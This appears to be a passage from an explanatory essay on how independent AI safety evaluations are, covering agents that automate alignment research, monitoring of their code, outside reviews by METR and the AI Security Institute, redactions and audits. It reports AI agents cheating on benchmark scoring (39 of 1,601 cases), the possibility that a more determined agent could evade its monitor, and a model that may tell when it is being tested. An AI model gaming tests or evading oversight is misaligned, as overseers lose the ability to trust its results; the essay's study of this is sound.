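The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, which covered seven of the ten failings. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison isn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because people couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The difference in cost is more informative, at about \$4 an hour for an agent and \$150 for a researcher.

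Fixed benchmarks and a separate program decided the scores, which is much better than letting the agents assess themselves. But the assessment was not fully independent, because language models graded some of the benchmarks and the monitor that read the agents' code was Opus 4.8, the same model the agents used. A later check, also by Opus 4.8, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), none of which became a reported method. This figure is best read as a minimum, since the check counted only cheating that Opus 4.8 could recognise. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined researcher could be a greater problem.

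In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This time, Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the audit was not an independent test. The seven-point gap may therefore understate the difference between the two versions. Chen and colleagues point out that the result covers only the ten failings, not alignment in general.

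Once developers have trained a model to do well on a benchmark, a good score on that benchmark is much weaker evidence of safety. A company that automates this research will need a steady supply of tests that its agents have never seen, and will have to keep those tests out of the training data. The leaks that Mythos 5 reported show that this is difficult.

The agents also need an existing benchmark to improve, so Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a limit of their approach. A hazard analysis has the same limit when a hazard is missing from its table.

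### What outsiders can see

Outside reviewers can provide some of the independence that a company's own staff and models lack. How much depends on what they are allowed to see and when. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports with access to unpublished material. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models directly.

| Outsider | What they examined | What they had access to |
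|---|---|---|
| METR (2025) | A pilot sabotage report | The unredacted report, an internal critique, sample data from alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's autonomy |
| METR (2026) | The sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material |
| AI Security Institute | Opus 5's cyber abilities and alignment | The model itself |
| The public | System cards and risk reports | The published text, with redactions |

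METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak and suspected that the model had other troubling behaviours that nobody had detected. It recommended deeper study of whether the model can tell when someone is testing it.

The other review from 2026 was more critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. This doesn't mean that the risk is high, but the review shows that an outsider with access can publicly disagree with the developer.

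Both reviews came too late to affect the release. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 before it published the sabotage report in February. METR's page on that report is dated 12 March, and its page on the research section is dated 8 May (METR, 2026). The second review covered only the section on automated research, so it was unlikely to reveal that the February report had overlooked the contractor platforms.

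Redactions limit what readers of a published risk report can judge. According to its risk update on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic removes text that would make misuse easier or reveal commercial secrets, then shows that text to an internal review team and some outside reviewers and asks them whether the redactions are appropriate. This is a reasonable compromise if someone outside the company actually does the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside review of the risk reports, but according to The Next Web it had not asked for one when the August report appeared. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed that report as moderately good news, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the published text cannot check.

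Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. These evaluators could see things that don't appear in a finished report, such as who changed the test code, whether anyone understood the change, and which runs the team discarded. They could also object before a release. But they would need the right to publish their objections, and pay that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, has called for outside evaluators "with real authority" and argues that transparency is no substitute for oversight.

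OpenAI has also proposed writing safety cases before training runs. This timing makes the evidence more independent, because a model that doesn't exist yet can't have helped produce it. The model's predecessor could have, though, so the company should still record which parts of the safety case an AI system wrote or checked.

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require audits of AI developers from 2028. The audits' value will depend partly on what auditors can access. An auditor who receives only the published documents can find contradictions and missing sections, but one who can rerun evaluations and inspect the test code can also find faults in the evidence.

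It will also depend on whether the auditor is allowed to question the developer's standards. Anthropic used to count a model as crossing its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if the model could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The Next Web reports that the threshold now requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The company may have good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague. An auditor who only checks whether Anthropic applied its own threshold correctly is doing verification. Validation also requires judging whether the threshold is strict enough, and the auditor can't do that without a view of the danger that doesn't come from the developer or its models.
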